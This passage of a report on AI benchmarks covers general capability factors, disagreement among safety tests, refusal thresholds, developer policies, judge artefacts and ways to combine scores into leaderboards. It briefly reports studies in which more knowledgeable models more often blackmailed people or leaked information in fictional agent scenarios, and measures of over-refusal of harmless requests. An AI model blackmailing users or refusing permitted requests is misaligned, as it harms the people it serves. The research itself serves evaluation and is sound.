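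Some of the formula's errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that goes beyond text. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Greg Burnham found a similar pattern using principal component analysis in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The second component weighted tests of computer use and agentic work positively, and tests of vision and very hard mathematics negatively. The five highest scorers on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

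This second component was only borderline significant, but later evidence supports part of it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' scores in those two subjects with their general scores. The advantage in software engineering appeared in most generations, which would be unlikely by chance. The disadvantage in math may be disappearing, since the math scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

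Burnham's first component explained about half the variance, much less than Zhu's. Burnham used a more varied set of tests and had to estimate many missing scores, so there is no single correct figure for how much one ability explains.

Burnham also gives two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Either would make scores rise together.

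### Whether the general factor is weakening

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that models are becoming more specialised. "G" is the first principal component of their scores. Krakauer calculated how much of the variance it explained in four periods, using one test of general knowledge, two of mathematics and one of coding.

| Period | Models with all four scores | First component's share |
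|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The drop to 64% coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But four models are too few to establish a trend. Their scores can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variance even if the tests have nothing in common. With three models, it must account for at least half. Krakauer acknowledges that the data are not enough to confirm a second factor in the last period.

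When Krakauer pooled the models instead, adding them in order of release, the first component's share of the variance stayed above 90% and ended at 93%. This is compatible with a lower share within each period, because the pooled group includes very weak early models and very strong late ones, and the gaps between them account for most of the variance. Models released in the same year are closer in general ability, so their particular strengths can account for more of the differences in their scores.

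Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that 7 of the 10 correlations between five tests were negative after removing the first component, but removing that component itself produces negative correlations. The five tests had almost equal weights in it, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on one test must be below zero on another. This makes the average correlation about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

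Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with coding (0.53), which suggests two narrower abilities. This is tentative because there were only 19 models.

### Why close rivals still split the categories

A strong general factor and split category wins can easily occur together. Suppose general ability accounts for a share s of the variance in every category, and the rest is independent from one category to the next. Then

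standardised score = √s × general ability + √(1 − s) × specific part.

If model P is d standard deviations ahead of model Q in general ability, its average lead in a category is √s × d. Each model also has its own specific part, and the difference between the two specific parts has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − s)). If these differences follow a normal distribution, the share of categories in which Q beats P is

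Φ(−d × √s / √(2 × (1 − s))),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is less than x.

If general ability explains 79% of the variation in scores, which is Zhu's figure, a model that is 0.3 standard deviations ahead in general ability leads by 0.27 on average across categories. Category-specific differences typically shift that gap by 0.65 in either direction, so the weaker model wins about 34% of the categories. If the stronger model is 2 standard deviations ahead, its average lead is 1.78, and the weaker model wins only about 0.3%. The table also includes a share of 50%, which is close to Burnham's figure.

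| Gap in general ability (standard deviations) | Weaker model's wins if the general share is 79% | Weaker model's wins if the general share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 42% |
| 1 | 9% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 8% |

If a general factor explains 79% of the variance in scores across twelve categories, a model 2 standard deviations ahead of another on that factor would score higher in all twelve about 96% of the time, but a model only 0.3 ahead would do so less than 1% of the time. The general factor therefore separates strong models from weak ones but is little help in predicting which of two models with similar general ability will lead in a given category.

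Buyers often compare models of similar ability. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5's capability at 2.65, o3's at 2.51 and GPT-4's at 1.60. Scores for the 17 notable models they list have a standard deviation of about 0.37, so GPT-5 was about 0.4 standard deviations ahead of o3 and nearly 3 ahead of GPT-4. If general ability explained 79% of the variance in category scores, o3 would beat GPT-5 in about 30% of categories, and GPT-4 would beat it in almost none.

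Not all of o3's wins would reflect real strengths, because the specific part includes sampling error. Real strengths also tend to extend across similar tests. A Claude model that does unusually well on one coding test will probably do well on others, so its wins will be less scattered than the calculation assumes.

### Whether safety scores follow the same pattern

The evidence on safety is much thinner, and it does not support a single general factor. The best-known early study is *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, named for the practice of presenting capability progress as safety progress. It found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026).

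Desai and colleagues tested 53 models themselves and compared the models' rankings on 48 capability and safety benchmarks. Rankings on knowledge tests correlated with rankings on reasoning tests about as strongly as they did with each other, as we would expect if one general ability explained scores on both. Safety tests with the same purpose often ranked the models differently, and many correlations among tests of refusal, of bias and of detecting unsafe content were close to zero or negative.

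Scores on some safety tests did correlate with capability. BBQ, the bias test in HELM Safety, includes questions whose correct answer is that the passage does not contain enough information. A model can get these wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. On the privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests, more capable models tended to do worse. One of these, WMDP, penalises knowledge that could help someone make weapons, so a model that knows more chemistry can get a worse score.

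How a test was scored also affected the rankings. Tests that used a judge model tended to rank models similarly even when they measured different things. Some of the apparent agreement between safety tests may therefore come from the judges.

Results are just as mixed for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on three agent-safety tests and found a median correlation between tests of only 0.22. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. But on R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work, it labelled only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it is unable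 to complete the tasks.

Wang and colleagues also compared safety with scores on two knowledge tests. Models with higher knowledge scores were better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (−0.44 between knowledge and safety). Knowledge had almost no relation to safety under jailbreak attacks (0.08). When Wang and colleagues added newer models, bringing the total to about 40, the correlation with safety changed to −0.16 in the fictional scenarios and 0.34 under jailbreak attacks, although changes of that size could be due to chance. Results from small groups of models can be misleading. In an earlier comparison, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

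Two other studies found little connection between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on LMArena, where people vote on chatbot answers. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where knowledge scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.47. But the correlation was only −0.03 after the researchers subtracted the averages for each model and each language, so a model was no safer in the languages in which it was unusually knowledgeable.

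The largest of these studies, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), applied factor analysis to 134 models' results on eight safety tests. One factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly. Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%, although the researchers could not firmly rule out a two-factor solution.

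Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated (correlation 0.01). Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether they refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look dangerous (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). The stricter of two models would therefore usually score higher on the first two tests and lower on the third, especially if it was much stricter.

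Within tests of refusal, one factor may explain much more. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89. This fits the earlier audit of HarmBench, in which separate scores for each subject area added little. A model that is much stricter than another will probably refuse more requests about both fraud and violence, but its strictness is no reason to expect more truthful answers.

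## Why models are strong in different categories

Two models with similar general ability can lead in different categories because their training prepared them for different tasks, because one refuses or flags more readily, or because their developers disagree about what a model should refuse. Some leads come from how testers wrote the prompts or marked the answers.

### Preparation for the test

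A model usually does better on a type of question it was trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this kind of preparation "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It isn't cheating, unlike training on the test's own questions. For example, if a developer adds thousands of multiple-choice medical questions to the training data, the model may outscore an equally knowledgeable model on a medical test because it has seen more questions of that type.

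*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows how large the effect can be. For each of ten tests, the researchers selected the web pages most similar to that test's practice questions and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. They trained another model on pages selected for all ten tests. The models differed only in their training data. The table shows how five of them scored on four of the tests.

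| Test used to select the web pages | HellaSwag (commonsense) | MMLU (knowledge) | TriviaQA (trivia) | WinoGrande (pronouns) | Mean of all ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| WinoGrande | 59.8 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 71.0 | 62.3 |

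Each specialised model came first on its own test or was about level with the leader. The WinoGrande model did little better on MMLU than random guessing, which would score 25. The model prepared for all ten tests had the best mean score but didn't come first on any of them.

Preparing a model for one set of tests can also lower its scores on others. In a longer training run, the model prepared for all ten tests scored highest on those ten but averaged 44.2 on 39 other tests, compared with 46.3 for a model trained on pages selected by a general quality filter.

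If models lead in different categories because they were prepared unevenly, then giving every model the same preparation should make their rankings more similar across categories. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, checked this with 61 models and 24 tests of language understanding, commonsense, science, mathematics and medicine. Before each test, they fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on the same practice questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

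They measured agreement between each pair of tests with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76 when all models had the same preparation. Ignoring ties, this means that two tests ranked 24% of model pairs in opposite orders on average before and 12% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. The share of variance explained by the first principal component also rose from 70% to 86%.

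Another of Zhang and colleagues' results makes it less likely that fine-tuning created this agreement artificially. For models not yet trained to follow instructions, they measured how well each one predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning. These measurements ranked the models much as their test scores did after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have revealed differences that already existed.

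It is less clear how far the result applies to the tests in this report. None of the experiment's 24 tests measured safety, and none of its models had more than 14 billion parameters. Many commercial developers do not let outsiders easily fine-tune their models, so researchers cannot repeat the experiment on most of the leading ones.

Many tests also have no practice questions. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a method that needs only one question with a known answer:

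1. The model practises on that question, with a reward for correct answers, until it has learned the format.
2. It then answers each of the test's own questions many times, without seeing the correct answers. The training rewards whichever answer the model gives most often.

Wang and Heckel applied this to two mathematics tests. In GSM8K the model works out an answer, and in MathQA it picks one from a list. The correlation between the two tests' rankings rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

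The same method greatly reduced the gaps between ordinary models and versions with extra training in mathematics. One small Llama model had a published score of 0.6% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while a version trained for mathematics had 50.0%. After both received Wang and Heckel's preparation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The ordinary model is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from one solved problem and its own guesses, so most of the original gap probably came from unfamiliarity with the task. (The published scores came from other researchers, whose test conditions may have differed.)

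Models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, kept their lead after the preparation, which suggests that they had gained real skill.

Developers have a reason to prepare their models for particular tests, because customers and the press compare scores. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses this as a game between developers and proves that the game has no stable outcome under current benchmarks, meaning that some developer can always gain by changing its preparation. If testers gave every model the same preparation, the game would have exactly one stable outcome under mild conditions, and that outcome would rank the models by underlying quality.

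That ranking would be useful to a company that planned to fine-tune a model for its own work. A company that used a model without fine-tuning it would still need the ordinary scores, because gaps in the model's preparation would also affect its users.

### Different thresholds

Two models that are equally good at telling harmful content from harmless content can still make opposite errors. Suppose both models score every item for how harmful it seems. Harmful items average 2 and harmless items average 0, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each model flags the items that score above its threshold, but the thresholds differ.

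| Threshold | Harmful items caught | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% |

On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, both models would be right 81% of the time. The model with the lower threshold would score 24 points higher than the other on a test with only harmful items, and 24 points lower on a test with only harmless items.

A method called signal detection theory separates ability from strictness. It measures ability as

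d′ = z(share of harmful items flagged) − z(share of harmless items flagged),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For the lower threshold, d′ is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, and for the higher one it is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, so the formula correctly shows that the models are equally able.

Real models can differ in the same way. In *Safety-Flag*, models decided whether to flag the same items from seven test sets. On WildGuard, a set that includes jailbreak attempts, Gemma-2-9B caught 88% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 25% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B caught 73% and wrongly flagged 12%. These figures give a d′ of about 1.9 for Gemma and 1.8 for Qwen, so the two models were about equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, but Gemma flagged more of both.

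A model's threshold for flagging items can also vary between categories, which can look like a special strength. Mistral-7B caught slightly fewer of the harmful items in BeaverTails than Qwen2.5-7B did (62% to 68%), but far more of those in a set called Aegis (96% to 70%). It also wrongly flagged 65% of the harmless Aegis items, compared with Qwen's 15%, and its d′ on Aegis was no higher than Qwen's. A test with only harmful items would leave out those false alarms and make Mistral look far stronger than Qwen on Aegis.

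Thresholds do not explain every difference between models. Llama-3.1-8B flagged most harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed more than half of the harmful ones. Llama was also much worse at telling the two kinds of item apart. Average error rates imply a d′ of roughly 0.4 for Llama and 1.2 for OLMo.

Developers and their customers can move a model's threshold by changing its instructions. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. Some told the model to answer directly when possible, and others told it to refuse requests that might enable harm. All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts, while the effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent.

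The average shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation. With that shift, a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's averages, would refuse 82% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe ones instead of 4%. The evidence comes mainly from ten open models, because the three commercial ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

A company can therefore trade one error for the other fairly easily, but usually needs a better model to reduce both. The best balance depends on the use. *Safety-Flag* calculates that if at most 5% of items are harmful and both errors are equally bad, OLMo performs best of the six general-purpose models tested, even though it misses many harmful items.

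Knowledge tests involve a similar threshold for how sure a model must be before it answers. A low threshold helps explain how a model can lead AA-Omniscience on correct answers but have a worse hallucination rate than other models.

### Different policies

Developers also want different things from their models. One developer might allow jokes about a named politician or detailed advice about medicines, while another might want a refusal or a warning. A test maker must mark answers by one rule, so a model trained to follow a different rule will lose points even when it does what its developer intended. Claude Haiku 4.5's low score for advice in regulated industries may be an example.

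Developers' published principles are often too broad to settle how a model should handle a specific case. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's principles for Claude include choosing the responses that best support life, liberty and personal security. Two developers could both accept this principle and still disagree about satire or medical advice. Developers also keep most of the technical details of their safeguards private, so outsiders often have to work out a policy from a model's behaviour.

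Hate speech is a good test case because people disagree about its definition. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective. They built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining 125 groups of people with standard phrases, along with about 379,000 positive or neutral sentences. Each system rated the sentences from 0 to 1. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so differences in ratings between groups could not come from the phrasing.

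Mistral's moderation service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.97, while GPT-4o gave them 0.59. This gap is hard to interpret because the systems use the scale differently. For example, Mistral's service flags a sentence when its score exceeds about 0.63, while the threshold for OpenAI's moderation service is about 0.40.

The positive sentences give clearer evidence of different rules:

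- Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan. OpenAI's service gave them 0.02 and 0.03.
- Claude gave scores of 0.86 or more to positive sentences that used slurs for Black people. OpenAI's service gave them 0.14 or less.

These scores are far from the two services' thresholds, so a small change in either threshold would not make the services agree. The services seem to differ over whether praise for a hateful group is hate speech. Claude and OpenAI's service differ over whether a slur in a friendly sentence is hateful. A system's lead on a hate-speech test may therefore show only that its definition matches the test maker's.

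The developers may not have chosen these rules. A system might treat every mention of the Klan as hateful because most mentions in its training data were hateful. The sentences were also artificial and only in English, so the results may not fully apply to real posts.

Lipphardt and colleagues also found differences in how models answer users. They sent sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages to 15 models, collected over 700,000 replies, and measured how often each model refused outright or gave an evasive or incomplete reply. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so for 38% of all prompts and GPT-4.1 for 21%. On German prompts about sexuality, the rates were 54% and 7%. A difference in general strictness is unlikely to explain so large a gap on one topic by itself.

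DeepSeek's online service refused or evaded 41% of Chinese prompts about religion, compared with 2% for GPT-4o-mini. The rate was about 24% when the researchers ran DeepSeek on their own computers. Part of the difference from GPT-4o-mini may therefore come from filters or instructions that the company adds to its online service and could change without retraining the model.

### The test itself

Category scores also depend on the judge model's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of these instructions, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The copyright results varied by 39.6 points, while the harassment results did not change. Two test suites could therefore use the same prompts, answers and judge model and still give very different copyright scores.

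*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judge models are less reliable on subjective criteria and on nuanced or regulated kinds of harm. Developers' policies are likely to differ most on these subjects, so it can be hard to tell whether an unusual score reflects the developer's policy or the judge's.

Judges can also disagree about which model is more cautious, as they did in Lipphardt and colleagues' study. The researchers' classifier marked 13% of replies from WizardLM, a model without safeguards, as evasive or incomplete, far below its 54% for all models together. ChatGPT marked 42% of WizardLM's replies that way, far above its 17% overall.

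The two judges, a classifier and ChatGPT, labeled evasion differently. When a user made a hateful statement and the model firmly disagreed, the classifier could label the reply evasive, while ChatGPT labeled it normal. WizardLM tended to agree with the user instead, and ChatGPT often labeled those replies evasive, while the classifier usually did not.

The order of the answer options can matter. In *Safety-Flag*, a model answered "A" to flag an item and "B" to let it pass. The researchers swapped the letters for four models on three test sets. Before the swap, on Ethics, a set of everyday moral judgments, OLMo missed 80% of the immoral actions and wrongly flagged 3% of the acceptable ones. After the swap, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%. OLMo seems to have favoured the letter B, whatever it stood for.

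Swapping the letters also removed the difference in strictness between Gemma and Qwen on WildGuard. After the swap, each model wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless prompts, and Gemma caught 70% of the harmful ones and Qwen 67%. Gemma's lower threshold in the original test may have been mostly a bias toward the letter A. Rewording the instructions had less effect. It reversed the main direction of a model's errors in one of 12 comparisons, while swapping the letters did so in four.

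The leader in a category can also depend on which tests the category includes. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the two mathematics tests had a tau of 0.55 before equal preparation, barely above the average of 0.52 for all pairs of tests. Two suites could easily have different mathematics leaders if each used a different one of these tests. With equal preparation, tau rose to 0.84. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how familiar the models were with each test.

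### Telling the causes apart

More training can make up for poor preparation. Thresholds and policies are mostly choices, although they may not have been deliberate. Differences caused by the judge, the wording or the answer order are artefacts of the test.

| Cause | What could remove the difference | How it would show in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Training on the weaker category | The gap shrinks when every model gets the same practice |
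| Threshold | New instructions or a new cutoff | One model catches more harm but also flags more harmless items, and d′ is about equal |
| Policy | A decision by the developer | The gap is largest on disputed topics, follows a consistent rule and persists with new prompts and judges |
| Test | A different judge, wording or answer order | The gap changes greatly or disappears when testers make one of these changes |

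A lead that remains after all these checks is more likely to reflect a real difference in skill. For most safety tests, the threshold is the easiest to check first, because testers need only add harmless items to each category and report both kinds of error. They can also rerun the judge on answers they already have, using different instructions.

Preparation is harder to check on a safety test. If testers fine-tuned every model to refuse a set of harmful requests, the models might learn to refuse more of everything. Their safety scores would then rise and move closer together, even if none had become better at recognising harm. The practice set would also need harmless requests that look dangerous, and testers would have to compare d′ before and after training.

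None of these studies measured all four causes on the same models, so they can't show which one matters most.

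## What an overall leaderboard score can and cannot show

Most leaderboards combine category scores into one number, regardless of why the scores differ. If one model does at least as well as every other model in every category, the method of combining the scores hardly matters. That model might tie, but it can't fall behind on the mean, average rank or lowest category score. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna came first on all six measures in *AFRIGUARD*, so no weighting of those measures would change the leader.

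When no model dominates, the method can decide the winner. The table applies three methods to the invented models.

| Model (invented) | Mean | Average rank | Lowest category score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88.2 | 2.0 | 60 |
| B | 88.8 | 2.8 | 85 |
| C | 89.4 | 1.4 | 55 |
| D | 80.6 | 3.8 | 50 |

Sorting the models by mean score gives the order C, B, A, D. Sorting by average rank gives C, A, B, D, and sorting by lowest category score gives B, A, C, D.

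The methods differ in how they treat C's bad privacy score. In the mean, C's smaller leads over B in four categories make up for its 30-point deficit in privacy. Average rank ignores the size of the deficit, so C's would be the same whether it scored 55 or 59 on privacy. The lowest score reflects only each model's worst category.

Other methods fall in between. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) mentions one of them, the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* category scores. It penalises very low scores more than the ordinary mean does, and gives B 88.8, C 87.3 and A 86.8.

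*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) adapts eight voting rules to leaderboards, treating each test as a voter. Even A can win under one of them, the Threshold rule, which picks the model that comes last in the fewest categories and breaks ties by counting places in the bottom two. A and C never come last, but C is in the bottom two on privacy, while A is second in every category, so A wins. Only D can't win under any of these methods, because A and C both dominate it.

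GPT-5.2 ranks first in Ma and colleagues' five language tests whether models are compared by mean score, average rank or lowest score. Second place depends more on the method. Gemini 3 Pro has the second-highest mean, 88.1, but is fourth on average rank, behind Doubao 1.8 and Qwen3-VL. It often scored a few points below those two, but each of them did very badly on at least one test. A buyer worried about a serious weakness would therefore prefer Gemini to either of them.

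### Small changes in the weights

The plain mean of five categories gives each a weight of 20%. Suppose privacy has weight *w* and the other four categories share the rest equally. B averages 89.75 on those four and C averages 98, so their overall scores are

B = 85w + 89.75(1 − w)

C = 55w + 98(1 − w).

B is ahead when 30w > 8.25(1 − w), or when *w* is above about 21.6%. Someone who considers privacy even slightly more important than the other categories should therefore prefer B, if the scores are accurate and the mean is the right way to combine them.

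A test maker can change the weights this much without intending to. If the privacy test had 120 prompts and the others had 100 each, pooling all the answers would give privacy a weight of 23%, and B would lead. A test's scale also affects its influence on the ranking. Deniz and colleagues rescaled a correlation from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1, which halved every gap between models on that test and therefore halved its influence.

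A developer free to choose the weights can often make its own model win. In the invented table, a weight of 18% on privacy and 82% on self-harm gives A the highest mean, just ahead of C. Rofin and colleagues looked for weights that would make each system win on SuperGLUE, an older set of language tests. They counted a system as the winner if, against each rival, the tests on which it did better had at least as much total weight as those on which it did worse. Such weights existed for 10 of the 22 systems but not for the other 12.

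Leaving a test out of an overall score is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 models on every set of four tests from SuperGLUE's eight. Across the 70 sets, six different models ranked first, and there were almost 60 different top threes.

These models were closely matched, and some leaderboards are much more stable. *FinTrace* (2026) scores 13 models on nine measures of how well they use tools for financial tasks. Replacing the mean with the median, or weighting groups of measures equally, only swapped the models in eighth and ninth place. In *DashArena* (2026), which tests how well models build interactive dashboards, three methods of turning pairwise comparisons into a ranking put all eight models in the same order. An overall score is easier to defend when a strong general factor underlies the category scores and the models differ widely on it.

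### Arrow's theorem

Since several methods have obvious drawbacks, one might hope to find a better one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this is impossible in one important case. Suppose there are at least three models and two categories, and each category supplies only an order of the models, without scores. No method of combining the orders can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of category orders.
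- It produces a coherent overall order, so that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
- If every category puts X above Y, the overall order does too.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the categories order X and Y, and not on where any other model comes.
- No single category always decides the overall order by itself.

Average rank fails the fourth condition. Suppose four weak models join the invented table, each scoring between 56 and 59 on privacy and below 80 on everything else. A beats them in every category, so its ranks still add up to 10. C falls from third to seventh on privacy, which raises its total to 11. A therefore replaces C in first place, although neither model has changed.

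Rofin and colleagues measured how often adding a system to a leaderboard changes the order of the systems already on it. They started with two randomly chosen systems from GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, and added the rest of its 30 systems one at a time. The order of the earlier systems changed about eight times per run under the Borda rule, which gives the same order as average rank, but never under the mean score.

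Because the mean uses the sizes of the scores, Arrow's theorem does not apply to it, as Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. But averaging assumes that a point in one category is worth as much as a point in another, or some stated fraction of it. Whether ten points on privacy are worth ten points on hate speech is a judgment about harm that can't be made from the test results.

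### Majority cycles

Another natural method is to compare the models two at a time and let the categories vote. This satisfies the fourth condition but can fail the second. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from HELM's results on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. In formal logic, one of its 57 subjects, three models had these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Time per answer (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
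|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Gordienko and colleagues count shorter times and shorter answers as better. On that basis, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another on two of the three criteria, so a majority vote across the criteria produces a cycle in which no model wins overall.

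The search found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but this count overstates how common cycles are. For each subject, the search covered every set of three of the 22 models and every set of three of the six measures, about 31,000 combinations in all, and one cycle was enough for the subject to count. In a separate analysis of particular sets of three models and three measures, cycles appeared in 1.7% of cases, compared with 5.6% for random rankings.

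Gordienko and colleagues also tested average rank. In each subject, they ordered the 15 most accurate models by their average rank for accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least two of the original 15 changed order. In world history, adding a version of Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's rank for speed but not GPT-3.5's.

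Neither result shows how often cycles or changes of order would occur on a safety leaderboard. The criteria treated as voters were accuracy, speed and length within one subject. A more accurate model is often slower, but privacy and self-harm scores need not conflict in this way. A test suite that rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones might have a similar conflict, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models good at one tended to be bad at the other.

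### When a coherent ranking exists

Arrow's first condition demands a method that works for every possible combination of orders, including ones that never occur. Gordienko and colleagues argue that this is too much to ask of a leaderboard, because real measures are related. They describe three patterns that rule out majority cycles:

- Single-peaked: the models can stand in a line such that, on every measure, results get worse as one moves away from the best model in either direction.
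- Group-separable: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each measure puts one whole group above the other. The measures may disagree about which group is better.
- Distance-restricted: any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The guarantee for the first two patterns requires an odd number of measures. The invented table is single-peaked because, when the models are arranged in the order B, A, C, D, each category's scores fall with distance from its best model in either direction. The majority ranking, C, A, B, D, is therefore coherent. But a hospital should not necessarily follow it, since C ranks first despite scoring 55 on privacy, which has only one vote in five.

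Gordienko and colleagues checked how often the patterns occur across 83 sets of three to nine models, all 57 subjects and various sets of measures. The table shows their results for three measures at a time. The four accuracy measures are slightly different ways of deciding whether an answer matches the correct one.

| Measures | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Coherent majority order |
|---|---|---|---|
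| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, and time or length | 82.4% | 88.3% | 99.9% |
| One of accuracy, plus time and length | 39.8% | 53.6% | 80.8% |

The near-perfect results in the first row are unsurprising because the measures almost repeat each other. In the second row, two almost identical measures can outvote the third, so the order is coherent largely because time or length has little effect on it. The same could happen on a safety leaderboard with two similar jailbreak tests and one privacy test.

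The third row is a better guide to measures that really conflict, and most majority orders were coherent there too. Across all sets of three to six measures, 93.7% were coherent, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. For 46.5% of the combinations of models and measures, at least one of the three patterns held in all 57 subjects.

Larger comparisons had more problems. For the only set of nine models, the majority order was coherent 80% of the time with three measures and 58% with four. Many leaderboards compare far more than nine models.

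If there is no coherent order, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats every other. When the measures were accuracy, time and length, one did in 84% of cases. If none does, they suggest publishing a shortlist, the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it. Users can then choose from it based on what matters most to them.

### Why varied categories make the order less stable

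Adding very different categories gives a leaderboard more information, but it can also make the overall order more fragile. Suppose a faulty judge tossed a coin to mark 10% of the answers in every category of the invented table except privacy. The order within each category would stay the same on average, but the gaps in the affected categories would shrink by a tenth, giving those categories less weight in the mean. C's leads over B in those four categories would add up to 29.7 points instead of 33. B's lead on privacy would still be 30 points, so B would have a higher mean than C.

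Zhang and Hardt used this idea to measure how sensitive leaderboards are to changes that should not matter. For seven test suites that average scores, they searched for the amounts of noise in each task that would change the overall order most. For eleven suites that rank models by how often they beat others, they searched for the lower-ranked models whose inclusion would most change the order of the top 20%. They compared these results with each suite's diversity, defined as 1 minus Kendall's W. A suite has a diversity of 0 if all its tasks rank the models identically.

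More diverse suites were more sensitive. When sensitivity was measured as the share of model pairs that changed order, its correlation with diversity was 0.96 for the suites that average scores and 0.61 for the others. These correlations seem to include two artificial suites at opposite extremes, one that repeats a single task and one with random scores. Including them would make the relationship look stronger.

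SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst noise reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six varied tests, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst noise reversed 54%. These are extreme cases, because the noise could replace about 99% of a task's correct labels. When it could replace at most half of the labels, it still reversed 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

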